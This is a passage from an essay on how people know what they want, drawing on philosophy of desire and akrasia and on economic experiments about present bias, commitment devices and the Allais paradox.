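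Ashwell considers whether people learn what they want from how things appear to them. A chocolate cake looks tasty as well as brown. Another glass of wine can look attractive to someone who has good reason to distrust that appearance, and flossing may never look attractive to someone who fully believes their dentist's advice to floss. This fits Omar well, because the game can look inviting to him while he judges it worthless.

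But Ashwell finds two problems with the idea that wanting something is a matter of its looking desirable, as a cake looks brown. First, research by Berridge and Robinson suggests that different physical systems may underlie liking and motivation, so something could appear valuable to a person who feels no motivation to get it. Second, the idea implies that young children should often assume that everyone wants what they want, just as they often assume that others share their beliefs. Children typically don't contrast their own beliefs with other people's until after the age of three, but they recognise that people want different things by about two and a half. Ashwell concludes that people have to attend to the thing they might want while also keeping "one eye" on themselves, because they need to notice an inner push or pull.

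### Katherine and the second child

Some wants are harder to notice than the urge to check a phone. Lawlor describes a woman, Katherine, who hears the words "have another" in her head while watching her son sleep. Katherine realises she has been thinking about a second child on and off, but she can't tell whether the words are a question, an instruction or an answer. She feels there is a fact about whether she wants another child, and that it is important to find out.

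Katherine starts to notice her reactions. While putting away clothes her son has outgrown, she lingers over the memory of holding a newborn. When an acquaintance says she is pregnant, Katherine feels something that could be envy. She tries saying to herself "I think I want another" to see whether it feels true. She may feel at ease, or she may think "No, that's not it". If she looks more closely at what she has been imagining, she may notice that the child is always just like her son. In that case, she may want to have his childhood over again rather than have a second child.

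Lawlor calls this causal self-interpretation. Katherine asks why she keeps coming back to these thoughts, rather than what it would be reasonable to want, and infers the want that would best explain them. Two signs suggest she is right. The want explains why these images have filled her mind, and the images change once she acknowledges it. She starts to feel hope or excitement, and she asks how they might manage to have a child instead of whether she wants one.

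Neither sign is proof. Lawlor points out that some people are so uncomfortable with not knowing that they cling to their first answer and try to live by it. Their relief may show only that they have stopped asking the question. People may also act on a provisional answer to test it. For example, Katherine might keep the baby clothes for now without being sure.

On this account, Omar can know that he wants to play the game even though he holds it in contempt. He keeps picturing the next level and is annoyed at the thought of stopping. Wanting to play explains both, even if he thinks the want is silly. His contempt could still bias him, because if he were ashamed enough of the want, he might tell himself that he was only restless. In *What Do You Really Want?*, an essay for The Philosophers' Magazine, Cassam lists the desire to think well of ourselves among the obstacles to self-knowledge.

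### Trivial and substantial wants

Cassam uses the example of Katherine to argue against theories like Moran's. He compares these theories to economic models of a perfectly rational consumer, and calls the being they describe *homo philosophicus*. Its beliefs and desires depend only on its reasons, so it could find out whether it wanted a gin and tonic by asking whether it ought rationally to want one. But a human whose doctor has told them to cut down on drinking may know they ought not to want one and still want it.

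The usual examples, like the gin and tonic, concern minor preferences. Cassam observes that people who value self-knowledge usually mean substantial self-knowledge, which includes knowing their character, values and deepest desires, rather than knowing what they would like to drink. Substantial self-knowledge often takes work. In his example from Proust, Marcel believes he no longer loves Albertine, but he is in anguish when he hears that she has left, and he infers from his suffering that he loves her after all.

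Cassam thinks that trivial and substantial self-knowledge differ in degree, and that people rely on inference even to know that they want a gin and tonic. They imagine the taste or remember last night's drink, notice how this makes them feel, and draw the conclusion so quickly that they are barely conscious of it. He says this explains how someone can order the drink and realise when it arrives that they didn't want it.

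The evidence for these rapid inferences is thin, since an inference that people barely notice is hard to tell apart from no inference at all. Lawlor is more cautious and accepts that people may know some simple wants immediately, such as wanting something cool to drink. It matters little for Omar which view is right, because neither requires him to approve of his want. Irrationality is a greater threat to substantial self-knowledge, such as Katherine's. She has to interpret faint and ambiguous signs, so she has more opportunity to dismiss one because she thinks she shouldn't feel that way.

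### Wants and pleasure

Eric Marcus, in *Knowing what you Want*, accepts that people sometimes have to work out what they want, as Katherine does, but denies that they usually know it this way. In one of his examples, Issa asks her roommate Rudy to tell her what she wants to eat. Rudy says ice cream, because Issa is always happy after eating it and regrets eating anything else. Issa may now know that she wants ice cream, but when she fetches the scoop she is acting on Rudy's advice. It is different when she wakes in the night craving it. Marcus thinks that inferring a want from one's own thoughts and images is too much like taking Rudy's word for it. The inference may help a person get in touch with the want, but afterwards they no longer need the inference.

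Marcus's account covers wants connected with the prospect of pleasure, including many wants about careers, partners and places to live. To have such a want is to take pleasure in imagining the thing. Someone enjoying ice cream doesn't have to infer what they are enjoying, and Marcus thinks someone looking forward to ice cream knows what they want in the same way. They don't have to judge that it is worth having. He remarks that people often want exactly what they would never choose. So Omar can know that he wants to play the game even though he has a low opinion of it.

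Omar's lack of enjoyment might show that he doesn't really want to play. Marcus imagines someone who longs for an affair with a film star, has one, and is miserable. That person could say "I wanted it, and it was a mistake" or "I thought I wanted it, but I didn't". Marcus thinks the second is more accurate, because in his view what people really want is what would give them the pleasure they anticipate. On this view, if Omar imagines that the next round will be fun and it never is, he only thinks he wants to play.

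On this view, people are often wrong about what they want, and this isn't strange. They regularly misjudge what they will enjoy, often because they haven't tried it. Marcus gives the example of someone who pursues a career in philosophy when poetry would have suited them better. By contrast, when someone is sincerely wrong about what they believe, we usually have to suppose that they are repressing something to understand how that could happen.

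This is a demanding idea of wanting. If wanting something only means feeling a pull towards it, Omar wants another round even if it turns out to be dull. Marcus can partly agree, since he accepts that in a secondary sense people want whatever they pursue because they expect pleasure from it. But his demanding sense is the relevant one for people who are trying to find out what would satisfy them. Omar can be wrong that he would enjoy another round even if he is right that he feels a pull towards the game.

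### Deciding what one wants most

Lawlor and Cassam assume that people discover wants they already have. The philosopher Charles Taylor held that interpreting our emotions partly shapes them and the desires connected with them. As Lawlor reports his view, someone who comes to understand her feeling as love or jealousy helps make it love or jealousy. Taylor added that choosing a word isn't enough, because she has to come to feel that the description is right.

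This would be hard to believe about Omar, who can't make the game stop attracting him by concluding that it doesn't. It is more plausible about what a person wants most. Suppose Katherine discovers that she wants another child and also wants her evenings back. Lawlor notes that people are seldom content to stay ambivalent, because they and others soon ask which they want more. There may be no answer until Katherine makes a judgement. If she judges that the child matters more to her, and her hopes and plans settle around this, then she knows what she prefers, and her judgement has partly created that preference.

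Lawlor does not think this explains self-knowledge in general, since people can get their wants wrong and often feel that they are looking for something already there. Both accounts could be true of Katherine, who may discover the two wants and then decide how they rank. If so, feeling irrational could do harm even without causing someone to misread evidence, because a person who distrusts all their own judgements might never settle on one, and so might never form the preference they are looking for.

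### Which wants irrationality can hide

Under all of these theories, someone can know an irrational want that they approve of. The man who ignores Tuesdays can ask himself which operation is more worth having and correctly report what he wants, even if he has the reasons wrong. Roche makes a similar point about a man called Francis, who does not want sexism in hiring to end and does not think it would be desirable if it did. Francis is mistaken about what is desirable, but he can still reach the right answer about what he wants by following Byrne's rule.

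The theories disagree about wants that the person rejects. On Moran's view, Omar can know about his desire for the game only as an outsider would, unless it counts as a bodily desire. On Byrne's view, he gets the wrong answer about what he wants unless he calls the game desirable in some undemanding sense. Ashwell, Lawlor, Cassam and Marcus all allow him to know what he wants while thinking it worthless. They seem to be right about strong cravings. Omar's craving for the game is keeping him awake, and it is hard to believe that he knows about it only as an outsider would.

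Wants that are felt less strongly are easier to miss. The trainee solicitor may have judged that a partnership was worth wanting and concluded that she wanted it. If so, her trust in her own judgement misleads her about what she wants, and dismissing her dread as irrational makes the mistake harder to correct.

Judgement is a better guide to wants that are based on it. Marcus describes dividing the breakfast bacon equally between his children because it is fair, and he knows that he wants to do this because he knows what he judged to be fair. Overall preferences are often like this, since people form them by weighing reasons. Byrne's paper is about desires, not preferences, but Ashwell quotes his earlier remark that he can investigate his preferences by attending to the beer and the wine. Omar can do the same with the game and a night's sleep, and he may well find that he prefers the sleep.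 He can then know from the pull he feels that he wants to play, and from comparing the options that he would rather sleep.

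## Wanting something against one's own judgement

Suppose Omar compares the game with a night's sleep, concludes he would rather sleep, and then plays until three in the morning. This is akrasia, which the philosopher Karyn Freedman describes as a failure of control but not an absence of it. Someone who eats cheesecake she thinks she ought to leave does so intentionally and voluntarily, and nobody forces Omar to keep playing.

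The next morning Omar says that he knew he should sleep but played anyway. Some philosophers would doubt that he knew it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* explains that freely choosing an option one judges to be worse overall is puzzling, and that an observer may wonder whether the person really judges it to be worse. Omar may have thought the game was the better option for him that night and known only that most people would choose sleep, in which case he is wrong about his own judgement.

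On Donald Davidson's account, Omar judges that sleeping is better in light of everything he has considered, but he also judges outright that playing is better, and he acts on this second judgement. The two judgements don't strictly contradict each other, because the first is relative to the reasons he has considered. According to Tenenbaum, Davidson thought the conflict between them is what makes akrasia irrational, but many philosophers deny that an akratic person makes the second judgement at all. If Davidson is right, Omar's report is true but leaves out his second judgement.

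### The unwilling addict

Harry Frankfurt's 1971 essay on free will contains the best-known description of someone torn in this way. Sider, in *Frankfurt's Compatibilism*, defines the terms. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, and a second-order desire is a desire to have a certain first-order desire. A person's will is the desire that produces action, and a second-order volition is a desire for a particular desire to be one's will. Someone can want to have a desire without wanting it to be their will, like the doctor Frankfurt imagined who wants to crave a drug so that he can understand his patients, but has no wish to take it.

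Frankfurt's unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants to stay off it, and he wants to act on the second desire. When he takes the drug, he can say that he is moved by "a force other than his own", as Frankfurt puts it in a passage quoted in lecture notes from Pomona College. According to a lecture handout from MIT OpenCourseWare, the addict acts on one of his own desires whether or not he takes the drug. But when he takes it, the desire that moves him is not the one he wants to act on.

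The addict's complaint makes sense only if he is aware of both desires. He disowns the craving but doesn't deny that he has it. Frankfurt contrasts him with a "wanton", who may have the same two desires but has no preference about which one he acts on. A wanton can know his desires too. If asked which one he wants to act on, he would be correct to say he has no preference, and this doesn't show a lack of self-knowledge.

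### Which want is the preference?

A friend who is holding the unwilling addict's money might accept everything he says and still ask what he prefers.

One answer is that he prefers to stay off the drug, because that is the desire he endorses. He has considered both desires and taken a side, so this is the closest thing he has to an overall preference. But it isn't obvious why a desire about desires should have more authority than any other. If he had doubts about his second-order volition too, he would seem to need a third level to settle the matter. People can also endorse a desire for poor reasons. One commenter on *You are not too irrational to know your preferences* suspected that some smokers wish to stop mainly because smoking is uncool.

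Another answer is that he prefers whatever he wants more strongly, and that his choices show what this is. Saying that he wants to stop requires no sacrifice, whereas he gives up money and health for the drug. Platforms that use people's clicks to decide what to show them rely on roughly the same idea. But if "stronger" just means "the desire he acted on", nobody could act against their preference, and akrasia would be impossible by definition. The addict's choices also conflict. On Monday morning he flushes the drug and books an appointment at a clinic, and that night he buys more. Anyone who relies on his choices has to explain why the one he made at night should count for more.

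Perhaps neither desire is *the* preference. Jeff Sebo argues in *Multiplicity, Self-Narrative, and Akrasia* (2014) that a person can rationally make two best judgements at once, one more comprehensive than the other, and rationally act on the less comprehensive one. Omar might judge that another round is best for someone who has had a horrible day, and also that sleep is best for someone with a job and a family. Sebo would still call him akratic for playing, because the judgement he ignores is more comprehensive. But on this view, there is no one thing that Omar thought best.

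This dispute matters less to self-knowledge than it might seem. If the addict tells his friend that he craves the drug, wants to resist and will probably give in, he has described everything the three answers are about. They differ over which part of his report to call his preference. The friend still has to choose which want to act on, because he must either hand over the money or keep it. If the addict has really weighed his reasons, "overall preference" best fits the want he endorses, but people can endorse the wrong thing.

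### Huckleberry Finn's conscience

In Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, Huck travels down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who is escaping from slavery. Huck has grown up believing that Jim is someone's property and that helping him is theft. He decides that he ought to turn Jim in, and sets off in a canoe to do it. But when he meets two men hunting for runaway slaves, he tells them that the man on the raft is white, and lets them think the man is his father and has smallpox. He despises himself for being too weak to do what he thinks is right.

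The philosopher Jonathan Bennett saw this as a conflict between Huck's morality and his sympathy. In 1999, Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder called it inverse akrasia, because Huck does the right thing while believing that it is wrong. On Arpaly's reading, Huck does the right thing for a good reason, not by luck. He has spent many days talking to Jim and has come to see him as a person like himself. That is an excellent reason to protect Jim, and Huck acts on it without ever thinking of it as a reason. Other philosophers doubt this reading, and ordinary affection might have led Huck to tell the same lie.

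Arpaly also applies the point to rationality. *Rational Akrasia* (2009), a blog post about her book *Unprincipled Virtue*, quotes her claim that people are sometimes more rational when they act against their best judgement than when they follow it. This happens when the judgement is badly irrational, so that following it would be a serious failure of rationality and acting against it a trivial one. People respond to reasons through reluctance, affection or unease as well as through deliberation.

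The trainee solicitor may be an example. Suppose her work is dull, her colleagues are unkind and she is good at something else. She has never put these facts together, but they are why she dreads Monday. She calls the dread irrational because it conflicts with her judgement that she should become a partner. She is right that they conflict, but the mistake may be in her judgement.

When people say "I'm being irrational", they often mean that they want one thing, that they judge another to be better, and that the want is the mistake. The first two claims are about their own minds, but the third is about what they have reason to do, and they have no special access to that. Huck is right that he wants to protect Jim and that he thinks he shouldn't, but he is wrong to regret the want rather than the judgement.

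Some philosophers think that being rational mainly means avoiding incoherent combinations of attitudes. They could agree with Huck that something is wrong with him, but he could become coherent by changing his mind about slavery.

### Preferring one thing tonight and another the day before

Economists usually study this kind of conflict by comparing what a person prefers at different times. In the present-bias model, people count what happens now in full and multiply everything later by a number called beta (β), which is below 1 for someone with present bias:

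value now = payoff now + β × (sum of all later payoffs)

The full model has a second factor, ordinary impatience, which makes payoffs count for less the later they come, but it can be left out here.

Suppose a smoker's beta is 0.7. A cigarette tonight would give him 10 units of pleasure now and 12 units of harm tomorrow.

- Tonight, smoking is worth 10 − 0.7 × 12 = 1.6, so he smokes.
- The day before, both the pleasure and the cost were in the future, so smoking was worth 0.7 × (10 − 12) = −1.4, and he preferred not to.

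If his beta were 1, smoking would be worth −2 on both days and he would never change his mind. At 0.7 he changes it without learning anything new, since he puts the pleasure at 10 and the harm at 12 on both days.

The smoker in this example always does what he prefers at the time, so he is not akratic in the strict sense. The model describes someone who changes his mind when the moment arrives, rather than someone who lights a cigarette while thinking he shouldn't. Real smokers may do either, and may find it hard to tell afterwards which they did.

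The model also doesn't determine which preference should win. One argument for the earlier preference is that the smoker holds it about every future evening and reverses it only when the evening comes. But someone planning ahead may forget how strong a craving feels.

### How well people know their own inconsistency

The day before, the smoker may know that he would prefer not to smoke tomorrow without knowing that he will change his mind. Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin introduced a second number to represent this awareness, the beta that a person believes they will have in future. A fully "sophisticated" person predicts their future beta correctly, while a fully "naive" person believes it will be 1 and so expects to stick to every plan. Most people are presumably somewhere in between.

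If the smoker's true beta is 0.7 but he believes it will be 0.9, he predicts that tonight's cigarette will be worth 10 − 0.9 × 12 = −0.8, so he wrongly expects to resist. If he believes it will be 0.8, he predicts a value of 0.4 and correctly expects to smoke, although he still underestimates the temptation. So people can predict their own behaviour correctly without fully understanding how inconsistent they are.

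Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks*, measured both people's present bias and their awareness of it. Over seven weeks, 100 participants chose how many tedious transcription tasks to do at various wages, either immediately or on later dates. They also predicted what they would choose when the work was immediate. They chose 10–12% fewer tasks for the present than for any future date, which gave an estimated beta of 0.83. They mostly failed to predict this. An earlier abstract of the paper estimated that participants understood 9–18% of their present bias, and the published estimate is 24%. At 24%, their believed beta would be about 0.96, so they expected to be almost perfectly consistent.

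A smaller experiment suggests more self-knowledge. Cerrone (2026) and her co-authors ran a similar study online over three days, with 80 people in the main analysis. Participants chose 14% fewer tasks when the work was immediate, and predicted that they would choose 10% fewer. The estimated beta was 0.70 and the believed beta was 0.80, which would mean that they understood about two-thirds of their bias. But in this model, neither the difference between 0.70 and 0.80 nor the difference between 0.80 and 1 was statistically significant, so participants may have understood almost all of their bias or very little of it. A simpler comparison of their choices and predictions suggests that they anticipated some of it.

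Present bias also depends on what people are choosing. In *Working Over Time*, Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2013) found very little inconsistency in choices about when to receive money, but considerably more in choices about when to work. This may be because people can save or borrow, so they need not enjoy money when they receive it, whereas they feel the tedium of a task while doing it.

Measured present bias also depends on how researchers ask about work. Reddinger (2025) had workers divide thirty to fifty minutes of tasks between two weeks, and compared their choices two days ahead with their choices just before the work started. Present bias was far greater when the workers knew that their choice would definitely take effect. This is a reason not to treat 0.83 or 0.70 as a fixed fact about anyone.

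Transcription is an unusual task, and participants had little experience of putting it off. People who take out payday loans face a similar problem repeatedly. These small, high-interest loans are due on the borrower's next payday, and many borrowers soon take out another. In *Are High-Interest Loans Predatory?*, Allcott, Kim and colleagues (2022) asked borrowers how likely they were to borrow again and compared their answers with what they did. According to J-PAL's *Understanding Borrowers' Decisions*, the sample was 1,205 borrowers at 41 lending centres in Indiana. The least experienced quarter underestimated their chance of borrowing again, but the other three quarters were right on average. These results differed sharply from what 103 experts had expected.

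The borrowers correctly predicted that they would borrow again, and they were also willing to pay a significant premium for an incentive to avoid it. Allcott and colleagues show that this willingness to pay implies they expected to give in to temptation and borrow more than they now wanted to. The prediction alone doesn't show that they saw themselves as inconsistent, because someone who calmly plans to borrow again would also predict it.

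Experience probably explains part of the difference between the borrowers and Augenblick and Rabin's participants. If so, people learn how inconsistent they are by seeing what they do, much as they would learn it about a friend, and need no special access to their own minds. The borrowers were accurate only on average, though, so some may have been too optimistic and others too pessimistic.

### Paying for limits

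People who expect to give in to temptation may pay to make giving in harder. The day before, the smoker with a beta of 0.7 would pay up to 1.4 to have someone lock his cigarettes away if he expected to smoke them otherwise. He would pay this much whether he believed his beta would be 0.7 or 0.8, because he would expect to smoke either way. If he believed it would be 0.9, he would pay nothing, because he would expect to resist without help. His willingness to pay therefore shows that he expects to smoke, but not that he knows how strong the temptation will be.

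In *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song tested this with smartphones. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults, who installed an app that recorded their screen time. They focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. A randomly chosen group could also use the app to set a daily time limit for each app on their phone. Changes took effect the next day, so people had to decide in advance. When they reached a limit, some could get more time after a delay of up to 20 minutes, and others had no such option.

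The limits were optional, but 89% of the group set one strict enough to restrict their usual use. In the final weeks, 78% still had such limits. Over 12 weeks, access to the limits reduced use of the six apps by an average of 22 minutes a day, or 16%. About half of this time went to other apps on the phone.

After three weeks with the limits, participants chose several times between keeping them for another three weeks and giving them up for various sums of money. On average, they would forgo $4.20 to keep the limits. About 58% would forgo some money, and 20% would forgo more than $10. In effect, most were paying to have less freedom, which would make little sense if they expected to use their phones exactly as they wished.

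If people had kept to the limits they set, they would have cut their previous use across all apps by 53 minutes a day. The actual reduction was smaller, mainly because they gave themselves extra time. Some of them must have decided in the morning that half an hour of Facebook was enough, then changed their minds by evening.

Participants who had neither the limits nor a payment to reduce their phone use underestimated their future use by about 6 minutes a day, or 4%, even though the researchers had just reminded them of their past use. Using a model of temptation, Allcott and colleagues estimate that participants underestimated its strength by about 25%. These participants seem to have known their own inconsistency much better than Augenblick and Rabin's did. Most of them probably had years of experience of spending too long on their phones.

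Demand for limits is an imperfect measure of self-knowledge. People may accept restrictions to please the researchers, or because they misunderstand an unfamiliar offer. These explanations are less likely when people keep using limits for 12 weeks, and those who used them most also tended to say they wanted to cut down. But the researchers had encouraged participants to set limits that matched their ideal screen time, and think the effect would have been smaller without this help. Only about 5% of people who completed the first survey already used an app to limit their phone use.

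It is also hard to tell why some people don't want limits. Some may be naive about temptation. Others may have nothing to fix, and 42% of participants said they used their phones the right amount. Still others may know themselves well enough to expect that they would get round the limits. Cerrone and her co-authors cite an experiment in which making people more aware of their present bias reduced their demand for commitment.

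Paying for a limit also doesn't prove that someone judges better when setting it than when wanting to override it. Augenblick and Rabin found that participants wanted 4–12% fewer tasks when they chose just after working than when they chose beforehand, so people's current state can influence their plans for later. Someone who sets a limit while feeling guilty may be too strict, and may have absorbed their disapproval of phones from other people, as Huck absorbed his views about slavery.

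The evidence on well-being gives the limit-setters only modest support. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a brief on the experiment, reports that the limits reduced signs of addiction, such as losing sleep or using the phone for longer than intended, but that their effect on overall well-being was small and not statistically significant. It also notes that short videos have become much more popular since 2020, so the temptation may have changed. A participant who paid $4.20 could know that she wanted to scroll in the evenings, and that during the day she wanted to be stopped, without knowing which would make her happier.

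## What people do when shown that their choices are inconsistent

People who give in to temptation often notice the conflict themselves. Inconsistency among several choices is easier to miss, because each choice can look sensible on its own. Suppose the flat hunter had not noticed that her choices ran in a circle until a friend wrote them down. She might then want to change one of them, or say the circle doesn't bother her.

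The decision theorist Itzhak Gilboa counts behaviour as rational for a person if they don't wish to change it when someone shows them an analysis of it, as Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020) explain in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*. By this definition, if the flat hunter looks at the napkin and wants to change a choice, her choices were irrational for her. Another tenant who made the same choices and saw the same napkin would be rational if he didn't want to change any of them.

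Under this definition, people have a lot of authority over whether they are irrational, but only after they have seen the analysis. The job candidate might feel irrational for being unable to rank two jobs, then stop feeling that way after learning that an incomplete ranking need not contain a contradiction. Before the analysis, a report of feeling irrational is at best a prediction of what the person would want afterwards, and it can be wrong.

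It is also unclear what counts as wishing to change. Dietrich and colleagues point out that a person might revise the choice, or might keep making it while wishing they didn't. Omar regrets his late nights but keeps having them, so he is irrational only if wishing is enough. According to Mongin (2018) in *The Allais Paradox*, Gilboa recognises that people who stick to their choices out of inertia may count as rational.

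### The Allais choices

The most famous case of someone revising choices in this way began at a conference in Paris in May 1952. Leonard Savage was there to present a theory of rational choice under uncertainty. During a lunch break, the French economist Maurice Allais asked him to make two hypothetical choices, and Savage's answers broke one of the axioms of his own theory. Allais published a version with prizes of 100 million and 500 million francs. Savage later described the choices in dollars:

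| | Chance of $2.5 million | Chance of $500,000 | Chance of nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First choice** | | | |
| Gamble 1 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Gamble 2 | 10% | 89% | 1% |
| **Second choice** | | | |
| Gamble 3 | 0% | 11% | 89% |
| Gamble 4 | 10% | 0% | 90% |

Savage chose Gamble 1 and Gamble 4, and he thought many of his readers would do the same. Gamble 1 guarantees a fortune, and a chance at a bigger one may not seem worth even a small risk of getting nothing. Gambles 3 and 4 offer almost equal chances of winning, so Gamble 4 looks better because its prize is much larger.

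These choices conflict with expected utility theory, in which a person gives each prize a number, its utility, and prefers the gamble with the highest average utility, where each prize's utility is weighted by its probability. We write u for utility and can set the utility of winning nothing at 0 because the scale can start anywhere.

- Preferring Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 means that u($500,000) > 0.10 × u($2.5m) + 0.89 × u($500,000). Subtracting 0.89 × u($500,000) from both sides leaves 0.11 × u($500,000) > 0.10 × u($2.5m).
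- Preferring Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 means that 0.10 × u($2.5m) > 0.11 × u($500,000).

Both inequalities can't be true, however much the person values money. But Savage's choices, unlike the flat hunter's, were not circular, because he could have ranked all four gambles from best to worst, for example in the order 1, 2, 4, 3. His choices were inconsistent only under the further rule that if two options lead to the same result in some circumstance, that circumstance should not affect which of them a person prefers.

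Savage accepted this rule, so he looked at the choices again. He imagined a lottery with 100 tickets, which pays out as follows:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | nothing | $2.5 million | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | nothing |
| Gamble 4 | nothing | $2.5 million | nothing |

In both choices, the two gambles pay the same if one of tickets 12 to 100 comes up, so he considered only the first 11 tickets. For those tickets the two choices are identical, since each offers $500,000 outright or a 10-to-1 chance of $2.5 million. He preferred the $500,000, so he switched from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 and concluded that he had corrected an error. He admitted that he still felt drawn to his original choices.

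Savage compared himself to a man buying a car for $2,134.56. The man is tempted to add a radio, which would bring the price to $2,228.41, because the difference seems trifling. Then he realises that if he already had the car, he would never spend $93.85 on a radio. Dietrich and colleagues observe that Savage doesn't explain why the second view is correct. The man could equally decide that he has been too stingy about radios.

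The arrangement of the tickets poses a similar problem. Hagen pointed out in 1972 that Gamble 4 could pay out on tickets 91 to 100 instead of 2 to 11. The chance of winning is still 10%, but Gambles 3 and 4 now give the same result only on tickets 12 to 90, and on the other tickets the second choice no longer matches the first. Mongin therefore considers Savage's reasoning specious. This seems too harsh, because Savage could reply that he cares how likely each prize is, not which tickets pay it. If so, his preference for Gamble 3 under one arrangement should hold under any other. But Hagen's arrangement suggests that people's willingness to revise their choices may depend on how someone else lays out the options.

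### Arguments for and against

Savage was defending his own theory, so his change of mind is weak evidence about anyone else. In 1968, Kenneth MacCrimmon gave similar choices to business people. They then read two written answers, supposedly from other participants, one defending choices that fit expected utility theory and the other defending the Allais pattern. The participants said which answer they preferred and why. MacCrimmon then interviewed them, and many moved towards the theory.

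The participants may have been trying to please the expert on decision-making who was going through their answers with them. A participant could easily take his explanation of an argument as a hint that it was right.

Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky dropped the interview in their 1974 study. Participants made the choices, read an argument and then chose again. Those who had followed expected utility theory read an argument for Allais's position, and those who had violated it read one for Savage's, so a wish to please the experimenters could have pushed people in either direction. In the final round, 17 of the 29 participants made the Allais choices.

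In a second experiment, Slovic and Tversky had a new group of 39 people rate the arguments before making any choices. According to Mongin, their ratings and choices disagreed sharply, with one favouring Allais and the other expected utility theory. Slovic and Tversky could not reconcile the two experiments. The people in the second one seem to have found an argument convincing without wanting to follow it.

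MacCrimmon and Stig Larsson found another mismatch in 1979. They asked 19 people to make many choices and then to rate general rules from 0 to 10. On problems like Allais's, ten of them chose exactly as expected utility theory recommends. But on average these ten rated the theory's rules lower than a rule in favour of certainty, which supports the Allais pattern. If the ratings were sincere, these people were inconsistent by their own standards, but nobody could have detected this from their choices. The ratings may not mean much, though, since participants tended to rate everything highly.

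### When people have already accepted the rule

All these experiments had few participants, and most tested whether people would accept an argument about a particular choice. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, began by finding out which rules people wanted to follow in general. Their main experiment had 110 participants, mostly students at Ohio State University, and tested six rules, including transitivity and independence. Independence is closely related to the axiom that Savage broke.

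For each rule, participants decided whether to let it determine a choice for them or to choose for themselves. This decision could affect their earnings, so they had a reason to take it seriously. About 85% accepted each rule.

Participants then chose between gambles that Nielsen and Rehbeck had selected because people often break the rules when choosing between them. Under one rule, someone who picks a gamble from a set of three must pick it again if one of the others is removed. A participant might accept this rule and pick a 20% chance of $10 from three gambles, but then pick a 40% chance of $6, another of the three, when only those two are offered.

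Accepting a rule did not make people better at following it. Those who had accepted a rule broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who hadn't, a difference that was not statistically significant. So people can sincerely state the principles they want to choose by and still be unable to predict their choices from those principles.

Finally, participants saw each rule they had accepted next to the choices that broke it. They could change their choices, give up the rule, do both, or leave everything as it was.

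Nielsen and Rehbeck also worried that participants might accept rules, or change their choices to fit them, because they thought they were supposed to. They therefore mixed in an absurd opposite of each rule, using the same neutral wording for both kinds. Under the opposite of transitivity, for example, anyone who prefers A to B and B to C should choose C over A. Only about 10% of participants accepted these opposite rules, so most were not just agreeing to everything.

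Nielsen and Rehbeck repeated the test of independence online with 500 people. The table shows what participants did when they saw that they had broken a rule they had accepted:

| | Number of violations | Changed choices to fit the rule | Gave up the rule | Left both as they were | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six rules | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% | 3% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% | 12% |
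| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% | 3% |
| The six opposite rules | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% | 11% |
| Independence (online) | 471 | 31% | 24% | 40% | 5% |
| Opposite of independence (online) | 216 | 31% | 22% | 41% | 6% |

Nielsen and Rehbeck count a choice as a mistake if the person changes it to fit the rule, because by then the person knows more about what the rule implies. In the abstract of an earlier version, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2019) concluded that most violations in their sample were mistakes. In the published paper, they say only that violations can be mistakes.

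The evidence that people broke a rule by mistake is strongest for the rule about sets of three gambles and for a rule that people should always make the same choice between the same two gambles. Participants who broke either rule changed their choices to fit it nearly 80% of the time. The evidence is also fairly strong for transitivity. People whose choices ran in a circle changed them to fit the rule two-thirds of the time, and they hardly ever gave up the rule instead. If the flat hunter is like them, she will probably want to change a choice when she sees the napkin.

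The evidence is much weaker for independence. People changed their choices to fit it only about a third of the time, and online participants were just as willing to change their choices to fit its absurd opposite. Far fewer people had accepted the opposite, 25% compared with 75% for independence, and those who had understood the instructions least were the most likely to accept it. But the online results make it hard to say that people revised their choices because they found independence convincing. Some may have been changing their answers to match whatever they had ticked earlier.

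The people who revised their choices to fit independence were not especially reflective either. The online participants took a test of reflection, made up of questions with tempting wrong answers. Those who scored below average changed their choices to fit independence about twice as often as they changed them to violate it. Those who scored above average made each change about equally often.

Participants who left an inconsistency alone may have been tired. In a version that charged people $1 to make a choice themselves instead of leaving it to a rule, they left 33% of inconsistencies alone at the first opportunity and 65% at the last. But some may not have wanted to choose between the rule and the gamble. Gilboa and two colleagues have argued that it is natural to hold on to both a general rule and a particular choice that conflicts with it.

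Some researchers simply show people their earlier choices and let them revise, without mentioning any rules. This puts less pressure on participants, but it gives them no new information, so there is less reason to trust the later choice over the earlier one. In a survey about investing for retirement, Daniel Benjamin, Mark Fontana and Miles Kimball gave participants more information but still stated no rules. They presented the same decision in several ways, so that anyone who accepted certain axioms would give matching answers. They then explained any mismatch and let people reconsider, over several rounds, without stating the axioms. Participants could still guess that the researchers wanted matching answers, but they had no expert's rule to defer to.

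### Doubting one's own choice

One of Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants said that the choices they switched were the ones that had troubled them most. This person seems to have had some sense that something was wrong before anyone pointed out an inconsistency.

The economists Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber study this sort of doubt, which they call cognitive uncertainty. In their experiments, people make a decision, such as how much a gamble is worth to them, and then say how certain they are that it was the best decision for them. They argue that people who are unsure of the right answer tend towards an intermediate one, and so respond too little to the details of the problem.

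Suppose someone would value a 10% chance of $100 at $10 and a 90% chance at $90 if they could work out what each was worth to them. If they are unsure, they might say $20 and $75. They would seem too willing to take risks when the odds are low and too cautious when the odds are high, but both answers could come from the same doubt. Enke and Graeber found that people who reported more doubt distinguished less between high and low probabilities.

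Doubt might also contribute to the Allais choices. A person who can't tell how much an extra 1% chance of winning is worth may ignore the difference between 10% and 11% and choose the larger prize. Gamble 1 requires no such estimate, because the $500,000 is certain.

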